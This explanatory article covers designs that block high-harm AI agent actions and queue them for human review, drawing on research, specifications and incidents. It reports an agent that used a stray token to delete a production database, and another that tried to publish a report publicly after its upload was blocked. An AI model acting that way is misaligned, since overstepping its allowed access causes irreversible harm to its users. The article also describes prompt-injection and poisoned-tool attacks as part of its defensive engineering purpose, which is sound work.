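# Queuing blocked high-harm agent actions for human review

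## What it means to queue an agent's blocked action

Queuing a blocked action is a design pattern for AI agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software. Some actions an agent proposes, such as transferring money or deleting a database, could do serious harm. A separate component blocks such an action and stores the proposal inside the system. The action has no effect outside the system until a person reviews the proposal and completes, changes or discards it. Offices have long used a similar process for cheques that need a second signature, and software companies now ship versions of it for agents.

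### From text to effect

A language model by itself produces only text. An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that search files, query a database, run a command, send a message or pay a bill. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and its arguments (the payee, the amount, the account number). A program around the model, called the runtime, executes the call and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is done. In *Cordon*, a system for holding back agents' side effects, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify the tool call as the point where model text becomes a system action. The tool call is therefore a natural place to put a check.

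An *action* here is a tool call that would change or send something, together with its exact arguments. Tool calls that only look something up are excluded. "Transfer 4,200 dollars to this account number" is an action, but "pay the supplier" is too vague to count. An *effect* is a change that an action makes outside the agent's own working space, such as a transfer of money, a deleted record, or a message delivered to a customer. The *commit point* is the moment after which the acting system can no longer reverse the effect by itself.

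Chen and colleagues say that a side effect *s* commits at time *t* when it becomes durable or externally visible, so that the runtime can no longer roll it back automatically. Whether it may commit depends on C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t), which comprises the user's intent, the agent's authority, and the system's policy at time *t*. A violation occurs when commit(s, t) is true but Allowed(s, C_t) is false. Because permission is judged at the moment of commitment, a payment that was allowed on Monday, when the agent proposed it, may not be allowed on Thursday, when the bank receives it.

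Many mistakes do little harm because someone can reverse them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for the acting party to restore exactly what was there before. It must have a full record of the prior state, it must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A bank transfer fails the second and third conditions, since getting the money back depends on the bank or the recipient. An email fails the third as soon as it arrives, even if the sender deletes it afterwards. Even restoring a private file from a saved copy can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased legitimate edits that someone had made after the agent's.

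A more capable model does not help once such an action has gone through. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers an agent that receives a new instruction halfway through a task and finds that some of its earlier steps conflict with it. The agent can abandon steps that changed nothing and undo reversible steps one by one. Compensable steps require something like a refund or an apology, which no algorithm can avoid after the fact. The remaining steps have no remedy. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it does not account for the possibility that a better model may propose fewer wrong steps. But it leaves two options for the errors that remain, which are to change the tools so that their effects are reversible or to delay the irreversible step.

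A *high-harm action* is one that would cause severe harm if carried out wrongly and would be hard or impossible to reverse. An action can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, a misspelt message may be impossible to unsend but bother nobody, while a charge can leave someone short of rent for a week even if it is fully refundable.

### The gate and what comes after a refusal

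A *gate* is ordinary code that runs between the tool call and the tool and checks each proposed action before it can take effect. It is outside the model because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

Gate designs differ in what they check. In *KAIJU* (2026), the gate checks four things before every execution: whether policy makes the tool available, how much latitude the caller has given the current task, how damaging the tool's author has declared the call to be, and whether an external authorisation service approves the call. No single party, including the model, controls more than one of the four. Each gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checks the proposed call against one written rule, such as whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. It reads the current state of a database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a structured reason. The gates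 are read-only and don't call a second model.

The *fallback* is whatever the system does in place of an action that the gate has not allowed. It can return an error and let the agent try something else, it can abandon the task, or it can queue the action. To queue an action, the system writes a *queue record* containing the exact action, its reasons and evidence, and its status. The record goes into a *local queue*, a store inside the agent system's own boundary that reaches no outside system. The action is then in *suspension*, meaning that the system keeps it but it cannot take effect until someone decides.

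### One invoice, followed through

In an invented example, a company runs an accounts agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and pays them through the bank's software interface. The agent is about to pay a $4,200 invoice to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The change may be genuine, or someone may have written in the supplier's name to divert the money, and the invoice looks the same in both cases.

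The model writes a proposed call to the payment tool with the amount, the new account number and the invoice reference. At this point the call is only text. The gate checks it against the company's rules and blocks it because one rule covers payments to recently changed accounts. The fallback then writes a queue record containing the call exactly as the model proposed it, the agent's reason for paying, the invoice and the date on which the bank details changed. The bank has received nothing, and the agent can move on to the next invoice.

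That afternoon a reviewer in the accounts department opens the record and phones the supplier, using the number from an old contract, not the one in the message that announced the new account. If the supplier confirms the change, the reviewer approves the payment and the *executor*, the component or person that holds the bank credential, makes it. If the supplier has never heard of the new account, the reviewer can restore the old account number and approve the corrected payment, or discard the record and find out who changed the details. After discarding the record, the reviewer has nothing to undo, because the action never reached its commit point.

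Mainstream developer tools already support much of this. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers who build agents with the company's software kit, describes what happens when a tool call needs approval. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, returns a resumable state, waits for the application to approve or reject the call, and then continues from that state. If review may take time, the developer can store the state and resume the run later. Unlike in the invoice case, the run itself pauses, so the agent does not automatically continue with other work.

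Cordon collects outward-facing actions in an "effect outbox" and releases them only after checking the whole task, including which information fed into which message. Chen and colleagues report that in 45 risky multi-step workflows, plain execution committed a forbidden effect every time, while Cordon intercepted all 45 before commitment. These are the designers' own figures, but they show that a system can hold effects back without asking a person about each one.

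### The PocketOS deletion

The case for some such barrier became widely known in April 2026 through an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Nearly all the press coverage goes back to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Crane. He posted his account on 25 April, about 30 hours after the event and before anyone had recovered the data.

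According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the test copy of its software. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It needed a token, a digital key that authorizes requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds with one web request from the command line. Railway's programming interface had no confirmation step.

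Railway agrees with Crane on the central facts but disputes some of the blame. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the token had access to the whole account, that narrower tokens existed, and that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane writes in his post that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all. He also believed that the backups were deleted with the volume, leaving a copy three months old. Abdelwahab says that Railway kept separate off-site disaster backups and that the deletion only made the user's backups look unavailable. Both men had a stake in the story, but the data was recovered, which supports Railway's account of the backups.

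In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine, by contrast, reports that data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered", which matches Crane's first post but nothing that either party said afterwards. A legal commentary on Mondaq mentions an outage of more than 30 hours. This is compatible with the 30-minute figure because the outage began with the deletion, while the 30 minutes began when Crane and Cooper got in touch.

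Other discrepancies look like plain errors. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", but no such command appears in Crane's post. Mondaq calls the deletion request unauthenticated, but the request Crane published includes a token field, and Railway confirms that it was authenticated. Entry 1469 in the AI Incident Database includes only what both parties support: a broadly scoped token, a deleted volume, disruption to customers and a later recovery with Railway's help.

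Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a text in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane had just asked the agent why it had done it, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. The useful fact is that, by Crane's account, the deletion went ahead even though the project's written safety rules were in place.

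The recovery does not make this action reversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because PocketOS could not restore the volume itself and had to wait for Railway's staff. In the meantime, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

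### What a queue would have changed

If the agent could have deleted a volume only through a gated tool, the deletion would have entered a queue as a record with the volume's identifier and a stated reason, and the staging task would have stalled for a few hours. A reviewer could have looked up what the volume was for, but might not have. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and a reviewer might well have quickly approved a record that repeated this guess.

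The agent made the actual deletion through a general-purpose web request with a stray credential, so a gate attached to a "delete volume" tool would not have caught it. OpenAI's guide likewise warns that its tool guardrails run only on the function tools to which the developer has attached them. A gate on the command line might have caught the request if it could recognise a deletion inside an ordinary web call. Crane's post does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Railway already had a form of the pattern in its own product, where its in-house agent stages destructive operations for the user to review, but the Cursor agent did not go through that product. The missing condition was what security engineers call *complete mediation*, which means that every path to an effect passes through the gate.

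Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions made through its API would stay undoable for 48 hours, as deletions from the dashboard already did. This fix applies no matter who sends the request, and it would have spared PocketOS most of its weekend disruption. Unlike a queued deletion, which does not happen unless someone approves it, a delayed deletion becomes permanent after 48 hours unless someone undoes it.

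### The parts of the pattern

The invoice example shows where the pattern can fail, and in what order to examine it. The fallback comes first. It must be *safe by construction*, meaning that its design prevents it from causing outside effects, whatever the model writes into it. The second point is the rule that sends this payment to the queue and lets hundreds of others through. The third is the contents of the record, which may be all the reviewer has to go on. The fourth is the strength of the suspension, which a stray bank credential could defeat, as the stray token did at PocketOS. Meanwhile, the agent is still running, and it may wait, work on other invoices or look for another way to pay this one. A person then has to judge the record well, perhaps as the fortieth that day, and the executor has to make the payment once, to the right account, under circumstances that may have changed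 since the approval. The last question is whether to queue the payment at all, since a supplier left unpaid for a week also has grounds for complaint.

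## What makes a fallback safe by construction

In the invoice example, the gate blocks a payment and the fallback writes a queue record. The model that proposed the payment also supplies the record's contents, and it may have read a forged invoice. The fallback therefore has to be harmless whatever the model writes, and engineers can check that with a short argument.

### The no-effect argument

Let W be the state of everything outside the agent's own boundary, such as the bank's ledger, the mail server and the supplier's inbox. Let Q be the contents of the local queue, and m whatever the model writes. The fallback takes all three and returns a new outside state and a new queue:

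F(W, Q, m) = (W, Q + r(m))

Here r(m) is the queue record that holds m. For every possible m, the fallback adds one record to the queue and leaves W the same as if the fallback had never run. Customers and suppliers keep changing W in the meantime.

The claim rests on these premises:

- The blocked call never reaches its tool, and no program retries it without a person's decision.
- Fixed code runs in place of the call, and all it can do is append a record to the queue. The model supplies the contents but does not choose the operation, the file name or the destination.
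- The store keeps the contents as plain data. No program executes them, opens links in them or evaluates formulas in them.
- The fallback runs in a process that holds no credential for any outside system and has no network route to one.
- No outside system reads the store, and no program inside the boundary acts on a new record by itself.

The argument makes no assumption about how the model behaves, so it still holds if the model is replaced. A better prompt or classifier, by contrast, only lowers the chance that something harmful gets through. An attacker who gains full control of the model's output by hiding instructions in an invoice can choose the contents of a record but can't use it to move money.

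The process that appends blocked actions to the review queue should have no credentials, so that a bug in its code can do less damage. It should also have no network route, because even without credentials, a bug could send data to websites that accept uploads from anyone.

Ordinary conveniences can break these premises unnoticed. For example, someone may put the queue in a folder that a cloud service copies to other machines, or a hosted error-tracking service may receive a copy of each record. Notifications are harder to avoid, because the reviewer has to learn that a record is waiting. If the model writes the subject line of a notification email, it has sent a message. The reviewer's screen can check the queue instead, or a separate program can send a fixed sentence with the number of waiting records. The model then influences when a notice goes out but not its wording.

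The argument also depends on how well the code behind it has been inspected. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such code should be small. Normal use doesn't reveal improper access paths, so finding them takes techniques such as line-by-line inspection, which is feasible for code as small as a function that appends a record. They also describe a suitable structure, the protected subsystem, in which other programs can reach the data only through designated entry points. For a queue, the agent's side would get a single entry point, for appending, and the reviewer's tool would get separate ones for reading and deciding.

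### Availability, discarding and size

Besides satisfying the no-effect argument, a good fallback has to be available whenever the gate can block an action. If the queue is on a remote server and the network fails, the gate still blocks the payment, but the proposal is lost and the agent is left with an error to work around. Storing the queue locally removes the dependence on the network. Local writes can also fail, for instance when the disk is full, and then the action must stay blocked while the run reports the failure. If the designer lets the action through to avoid losing work, a full disk will cause a payment to go out without review.

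The reviewer must also be able to discard the record without leaving a trace outside the system. This mostly follows from the no-effect argument, but it fails if the system does something extra when it queues the record, such as reserving stock for the order or notifying the supplier that payment is on its way. Discarding the record then requires a second outside action to cancel the reservation or correct the message. An internal log of the discarded record doesn't cause this problem, and an auditor will probably want one.

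Finally, the queue needs a size limit. An agent stuck in a loop can propose the same payment thousands of times, and if the queue shares a disk with a live database, the records can bring the database down. Saltzer and Schroeder count such denial of use as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of data. A full queue should refuse new records while the gate keeps blocking actions. Deleting the oldest records would silently discard decisions that somebody still has to make. Shortening long records is no better, because the reviewer might approve a payment without seeing the end of its record.

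### Harms outside the argument

The no-effect argument covers the time between the block and the review, and it depends on an unchanged W being harmless. But if the invoice is genuine, an unchanged W means the supplier goes unpaid. The argument leaves out harm from not acting, and in some settings the harm from delay outweighs the risk of acting.

Safety by construction also doesn't cover harm that comes through the reviewer. A queue record is text that a model wrote, possibly under an attacker's influence, for a person with the authority to pay. It might contain the sentence "Supplier confirmed the new account by phone this morning", and the reviewer might believe it. The fallback itself doesn't change W, but the reviewer's next step depends on Q and can change W. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a separation that allows no flow of information or control between compartments.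 A review queue can't have that property, because its purpose is to carry information to someone who then acts. The record may also expose data, such as a customer's medical details, to a reviewer who has no legitimate reason to see it.

Saltzer and Schroeder warn that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". The warning applies to PocketOS, where the deletion would have bypassed even a flawless queue.

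### Earlier forms of the idea

The default of refusing access comes from computer security. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system should start from no access and identify the conditions that permit it. If a system instead starts from access and lists the cases to refuse, a forgotten case lets someone in. Queuing extends the principle to what happens after a refusal by keeping the proposed action for human review. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a term for this human step, *prescript*, which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

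Vehicle engineers had to plan for faults in a machine that is already moving. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition*. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains this as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The British standards body BSI's definition, *Minimal risk condition*, adds that the right form depends on the setting and the fault. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor may stop immediately.

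A Level 4 vehicle must handle its own failures within a defined operating area. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* reports that, under the standard, a vehicle does not qualify as Level 4 if it reaches a minimal risk condition in only some of the circumstances that require one. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of these conditions because its systems can degrade in different ways. An agent needs a similar but simpler hierarchy. It should queue the action or, if the queue is full or broken, refuse the action and report the failure.

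Pausing a queued action is safer than stopping a car in one way. A car that cannot continue still has momentum and traffic behind it, whereas holding a payment before its commit point leaves the accounts unchanged. This advantage disappears when the blocked action is the middle step of a longer change. If an agent has taken a customer's old subscription offline and must wait for approval to start the new one, the customer has no working subscription during the wait.

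The closest precedent is the *Simplex architecture* from control engineering, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an unverified high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller that can halt it or perform other basic safe operations, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used this arrangement to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems.

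In an agent, the model is the high-performance controller, the gate is the monitor, and the append to the queue is the safe controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that the backup should be a different kind of component from the one it backs up, because redundant copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. If a second language model chose the fallback, the forged invoice that fooled the first might fool it too, whereas an append function doesn't interpret the invoice.

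It is less certain how far the guarantees carry over to agents. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give to industrial plants, cites Simplex as a precedent for treating a capable AI component as untrusted at the point of execution, but disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified control system. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers the transfer an open problem, since an agent's failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. This mostly affects the monitor, because recognising a dangerous payment is hard and the no-effect argument doesn't make it easier. The safe controller is easier to build for an agent than for an aircraft, because it doesn't have to control a plane in flight.

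### What else can follow a block

A local queue is one of several possible responses to a blocked action. They differ in what they write and how much of the agent's work they preserve.

| Response to the block | What it writes | What work it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | Nothing further outside; effects of earlier steps remain | Finished steps; the proposal survives only if a log holds it |
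| Let the agent revise the action | Nothing at first; the revised action takes effect if the gate allows it | The task continues, usually without the original proposal |
| Ask the user and wait in the session | A question on the user's screen | Everything, while the session lasts; the run stands still |
| Execute now and undo later if necessary | The full effect, then perhaps a second change to reverse it | The task continues, but later steps rest on an effect that may disappear |
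| Save a draft in the target system | A record in an outside system, made with a credential for that system | The proposal, in a form the target system can send or carry out |
| Append to a local queue | One record inside the agent system's boundary | The exact action and its reasons, plus any other work that does not depend on it |

Ending the run and asking in the session also leave the outside world unchanged, so the queue is no safer than either. Its advantage is that the agent can continue with other work. If the accounts agent stops at the first doubtful invoice, the rest of the afternoon's payments don't get made. If it asks and waits while the only person who can answer is at lunch, all the other invoices are delayed too, and the question may be lost if someone closes the window.

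Executing an action first and undoing it later relies on the undo working. This is reasonable when the target system guarantees the undo, as Railway now does for deleted volumes, but it is a bad choice for a bank transfer.

A draft in the target system is the fallback most easily mistaken for a queue, but its safety depends on how that system behaves, which the agent's designers can't establish by inspecting their own code. Suppose the accounts agent saves the doubtful payment as a draft in the bank's own portal. It needs a login to the bank to do this, so the premise about credentials already fails, and the company must now trust the bank's permissions to separate saving from sending. A colleague with access to the portal may release the draft in a batch with forty others. The portal may also react to new drafts in ways that the agent's designers never learned about. Such drafts can still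 be useful, and reviewers may prefer to work in a system they know.

### A fallback the agent chose for itself

If nobody designs the fallback, the agent may choose its own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call in place of a person. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied this, and the system asked the user what to do next.

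The agent's substitute, posting the report on a public site, falls well short of the premises. It writes to an outside system over the network, and deleting the report would not restore the earlier state once a stranger has copied it. The agent probably thought the substitute was reasonable because people could at least open the report there. A designed fallback would have saved the report locally with a note of its intended destination, and at worst the report would have been late.

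A second check on the improvised action prevented the leak. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode relies on classification and does not eliminate risk. Such a check has to recognise each bad substitute the agent invents, whereas appending to a private store needs no such recognition. Anthropic selected this incident as one of three for a post promoting the feature and gave no logs or count of similar cases, so it is evidence that agents do this, but not of how often.

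*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an operations research paper, describes a fallback as "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". At Anthropic, it was the agent that improvised. The paper recommends that when monitoring shows trouble, the system narrow the range of permitted actions, return to a conservative policy or defer to a person, with triggers that its designers set in advance. A local queue defers to a person by holding the blocked action until someone is available to review it.

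### Drafts as persistent state

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of a system that stops risky actions short of execution. The system is a gateway that derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request, listing the kinds of action, the records and the amounts that the request justifies. It then compares each tool call with the certificate and chooses one of six outcomes. It can execute the call, or it can deny it or ask for clarification, which leaves nothing pending. It can also create a draft, run a preflight check of the likely impact or require confirmation, all of which keep the action pending without carrying it out.

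Zhu and Wang ran three open-weight models through 34 synthetic tasks, three times each. Of the 306 trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request and 108 were benign. The system completed no unsafe action in the 198, but it accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the user's request. In 24 of these the amount was too large, as when a request to record 23.50 becomes an entry for 2,350. The other 16 came from poisoned tool descriptions, which steered the model towards a deletion disguised as the creation of a record.

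Much of the reason the system completed no unsafe actions is the way it handles writes. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, with no language model involved, the underlying gateway also completed no unsafe actions, even without certificates, because it turned all 132 proposals that reached the routing stage into drafts. Adding handwritten certificates cut the number of drafts to 44. Holding writes as drafts prevented their effects, and the certificates reduced the number of drafts people had to review. Zhu and Wang did not run the real models without the certificate layer, so its contribution in the 306 trials is unknown.

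Zhu and Wang count the 40 drafts as failures of authorization, even though no effect followed. A draft outlasts the conversation that produced it. It takes up a reviewer's time, it can carry misleading content into the approval process, and someone may approve it after everyone has forgotten where it came from. An attacker can also create plausible drafts in bulk to wear reviewers down. In the notation above, a draft leaves W unchanged but enlarges Q, and Q influences what people later do to W. The same is true of records in a local queue. Zhu and Wang conclude that when a proposal contradicts the request, a system should deny or question it before creating any draft, and that it should create drafts only for high-risk actions that fit the request.

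The benign trials show the arrangement's drawbacks. None of the 108 counted as strictly completed, and 36 ended in a draft that a person could review. The zero overstates the problem because strict completion excludes anything that needs review, even a correct draft. The larger problem is that the model produced a malformed call in 67 trials, which the queue could not repair, so the reviewer had nothing to approve.

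Tighter limits improved safety but reduced usefulness. When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for amounts and records, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0 and useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They wrote those rules after seeing the failures, so new attacks would probably do better against them. The tasks were also synthetic and no real reviewer took part, so the study doesn't show how many of the 40 unsafe drafts a person would have approved.

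### When the unchanged state is the unsafe one

Blocking an action leaves the current state in place, which is not safe if that state is already dangerous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, examine this problem in agents that repeatedly rewrite parts of their own software. A language model proposes new versions of a program that checks whether requests have permission, and tests determine which versions may run. In one experiment, the current version was already failing when two replacements were proposed. If all three versions failed the tests, a common rule was to reject the replacements and keep the current version. Under this rule, the system detected the fault and rejected both bad replacements, but the faulty program kept approving actions it should have refused.

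Zhang and colleagues compared keeping the current version with falling back to the original, correct program, using the same 42 failed programs for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the candidate repairs failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current version restored safety in none of these cases, and the fallback restored it in all of them. These results follow almost directly from the two rules, since the original program was correct by design. The more informative finding is that all the candidates sometimes failed even when strong models proposed them.

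Queuing an action can prolong a harm that the action would have stopped. Suppose the agent finds that a script is emailing customers' invoices to the wrong people and proposes to replace it. Replacing live software is a high-harm action, so the gate queues it, and the emails continue until someone opens the record. The no-effect argument still holds, since the fallback had no external effect. The system needs a further safe step, such as pausing the script, which its designers must authorise in advance. Zhang and colleagues likewise pause execution when no available version passes the tests.

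They also found that a fallback can become unsafe when conditions change. When a new kind of permission made older programs unsafe, systems that relied on stored test scores kept running unsafe versions in 22 of 48 histories, even though every affected archive contained a correct version. Updating the scores under the new conditions reduced that to zero on the original tests, but three programs were still unsafe on a separate set. The assumptions behind a queue can also stop being true. For example, a private store stops being private when someone adds its folder to a shared backup, so engineers have to recheck the assumptions whenever the deployment changes.

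## Deciding which actions are queued

The accounts agent in the invoice example proposes hundreds of payments a week. The gate needs to queue the payment to the forged account, but if it queued every payment, the accounts department would be back to checking every invoice by hand. The gate's *routing rule* assigns an outcome to each proposed action, so it largely determines how much harm the queue prevents and how much work it creates.

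### What a routing rule can use

Five facts about an action matter most:

- *Severity* is how much harm the action does if it is wrong. For a payment, the amount is a fair first estimate.
- *Reversibility* is whether the acting system can undo the action by itself.
- *Reach* is how many people, records or systems the action touches. A mistaken message to one customer is a nuisance, and the same message to 40,000 customers is a crisis.
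- *Uncertainty* is how likely the action is to be wrong, given what the gate can check. Bank details that changed yesterday raise it.
- *Authority* is whether the person behind the task asked for this action and had the right to ask.

Severity, reversibility and reach put an action in a risk tier, and each tier has a minimum level of caution. Actions in the lowest tier run unless something looks wrong, those in the middle tier run only if the gate can confirm the details, and those in the top tier always go to a person. Uncertainty or doubtful authority can make the treatment stricter but not looser. If the five factors were added into one score instead, a reassuring value on one could cancel an alarming value on another. For example, a $90,000 transfer to a supplier of six years could fall under the limit because its uncertainty is low.

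The gate should look these facts up rather than rely on the model's estimates, which may be wrong. A gate that relied on the PocketOS agent's estimate of what its deletion would affect would have let the deletion through. A program can check which services use a storage volume, how often the company has paid an account, or how many addresses are on a mailing list.

A rule that checks each action separately is also easy to get around, even by accident. If payments above $5,000 need review, an agent that pays a $12,000 invoice in three instalments of $4,000 never triggers one. The gate therefore has to keep running totals for each supplier and each task.

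The rule uses these facts to decide whether to *allow* the action, *modify* it by changing some arguments before it runs, *queue* it, or *deny* it. The cases below are invented.

| Proposed action | What the gate finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $380 to a supplier of six years | The amount matches the purchase order and the account is unchanged | Allow |
| Email a payment notice to a supplier, with a second outside address in copy | Only the supplier's address is on file | Modify by removing the second address |
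| Pay $4,200 to an account that changed yesterday | Nobody has confirmed the new account | Queue |
| Pay $90,000 to a supplier of six years | Everything matches, but the amount is in the top tier | Queue |
| Switch off the log of outgoing payments | No task of this agent requires it | Deny |

Modifying an action works when the safe version is obvious, as it is with the stray address. Otherwise, the gate can produce an action that nobody chose, such as cutting the $4,200 supplier payment to a permitted $1,000.

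### Why forbidden actions stay out of the queue

Queuing an action is riskier than denying it, because it puts the action in front of someone who can approve it, often with one click, beside a justification that the model wrote. A designer might overlook this risk and queue everything doubtful for people to sort out, since denying seems harsher and neither step has an outside effect by itself.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for gates around agents, defines an action as *forbidden* if the gate must block it whatever the circumstances. Examples include deleting a production database, sending data to a domain known to be malicious and disabling security controls. The gate checks for forbidden actions before it considers any context, so it blocks the database deletion even if someone claims the chief executive urgently needs it. Errico treats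 human approvers as only partly trusted, because an attacker can deceive or pressure them.

Repeated requests raise the risk of a wrong approval. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one in a hundred requests of this kind. If an agent under an attacker's control makes fifty of them, and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Denying these requests outright removes that chance and keeps the fifty records from burying legitimate ones.

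The company can still do these things. For example, an engineer who wants to retire an old database can log in and delete it. The rule prevents an agent from starting such an action and having a tired colleague approve it.

A list of forbidden actions stops only the ones the gate can recognise. Errico's sample rule looks for "DROP DATABASE" in a call to a database tool, so it would have missed the PocketOS agent's web request, which contained neither word and went to a different tool. The list therefore can't be the main defence, and the gate also needs Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default of stopping whatever the designers haven't permitted. If unfamiliar actions are rare, queuing those that aren't on the forbidden list is a sensible default.

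### Actions that the gate can neither allow nor deny

In AARM, a policy is a function of the proposed action *a* and the session context *C*, which includes the user's original request, the agent's earlier actions, the data it has read and the results its tools returned. The context matters because two actions that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. An agent may have permission to query the customer database and to send email, but emailing an outsider immediately after reading customers' personal data looks like a leak.

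AARM sorts actions into four categories:

| Category | Standing policy | What the context adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Hard limit | The gate ignores it | Deny |
| Context-dependent deny | Allows the action | Conflict with what the user asked for | Deny |
| Context-dependent allow | Denies the action | Clear fit with what the user asked for | Allow, or ask a person |
| Context-dependent defer | Allows or denies it | Too little information, or conflicting signals | Suspend |

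Errico illustrates the last category with a credential rotation, the replacement of a password or digital key with a new one. The agent starts the rotation outside the usual maintenance window, the user's request is ambiguous, and no earlier step explains why the rotation is needed. Allowing it could cut off every program that still uses the old credential, and an intruder would do the same thing to lock out the owners, but denying it could leave a leaked credential in use. The gate suspends the action because the session doesn't contain enough information to decide, while an outside source might, such as a maintenance ticket or the engineer on duty.

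AARM has two decisions that would put an action in a queue. *Step-up* means the action waits for a person's approval, and *defer* means it waits for missing information, which a program may be able to supply. For example, a $90,000 payment needs a person's approval even when every fact is known. If a payment is held because the supplier database is offline, it may need only the database to come back online.

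The specification requires a gate to defer in three cases: a rule refers to context that the session doesn't contain yet, two rules of equal priority give conflicting decisions, or, in systems that use a confidence score, the score falls below the operator's limit. Ordinary code can test for the first two cases exactly, but the third test is only as reliable as the score.

The context-dependent allow category is more permissive than the tiers described above because context can loosen a rule. This is usually reasonable. For example, if the user asked the agent to clean up yesterday's test data and the records belong to that user, blocking the deletion has no benefit. But the context *C* also contains tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. A careful designer would let only the user's own request loosen a rule and let everything else in the context tighten it.

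Judging whether an action fits the request is the hard part, and AARM mostly leaves it open. One suggestion is to convert the request *r* and the action *a* into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compute a distance:

d(r, a) = 1 − cos(embed(r), embed(a))

A large distance suggests that the agent has drifted from its task. This check could catch an agent that opens confidential strategy documents while preparing for a routine meeting. It would be unlikely to catch the invoice payment, since paying a thief's account is about as close in meaning to "pay this invoice" as paying the supplier's. Errico doesn't set a threshold for the distance and reports no measurements for any part of the specification.

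### Training a model to choose

Deciding which actions to queue requires turning words like "ambiguous" and "high-impact" into decisions on particular actions. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to do this. For each proposed action, the model reads the user's task, any note on the user's preferences, the earlier steps and the call itself. It then chooses execute, ask or refuse, which roughly match allow, queue and deny.

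The researchers collected training examples by letting an agent work on running copies of business applications, including a ticketing system, a health records system and a password manager. They added steps from five public benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 steps, 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing. Two language models labelled every step using a list of fourteen patterns. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked the entire test set, where they report 92 percent human agreement.

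Five of the patterns call for asking:

- a required detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment;
- the authority for the action is unclear or second-hand;
- the action is a single irreversible step with a large impact;
- the target is ambiguous, as when two files share a name;
- the action relies on a state that nobody has checked.

Only some blocked actions are suitable for a queue. A queue record holds an exact action, so a payment with no amount can't be queued. If a detail is missing or the target is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. An action blocked because authority is unconfirmed or the step is irreversible can go to a reviewer unchanged.

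The model gives a probability to each choice, p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If p_R is the largest, the action is refused outright. Otherwise the gate computes

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

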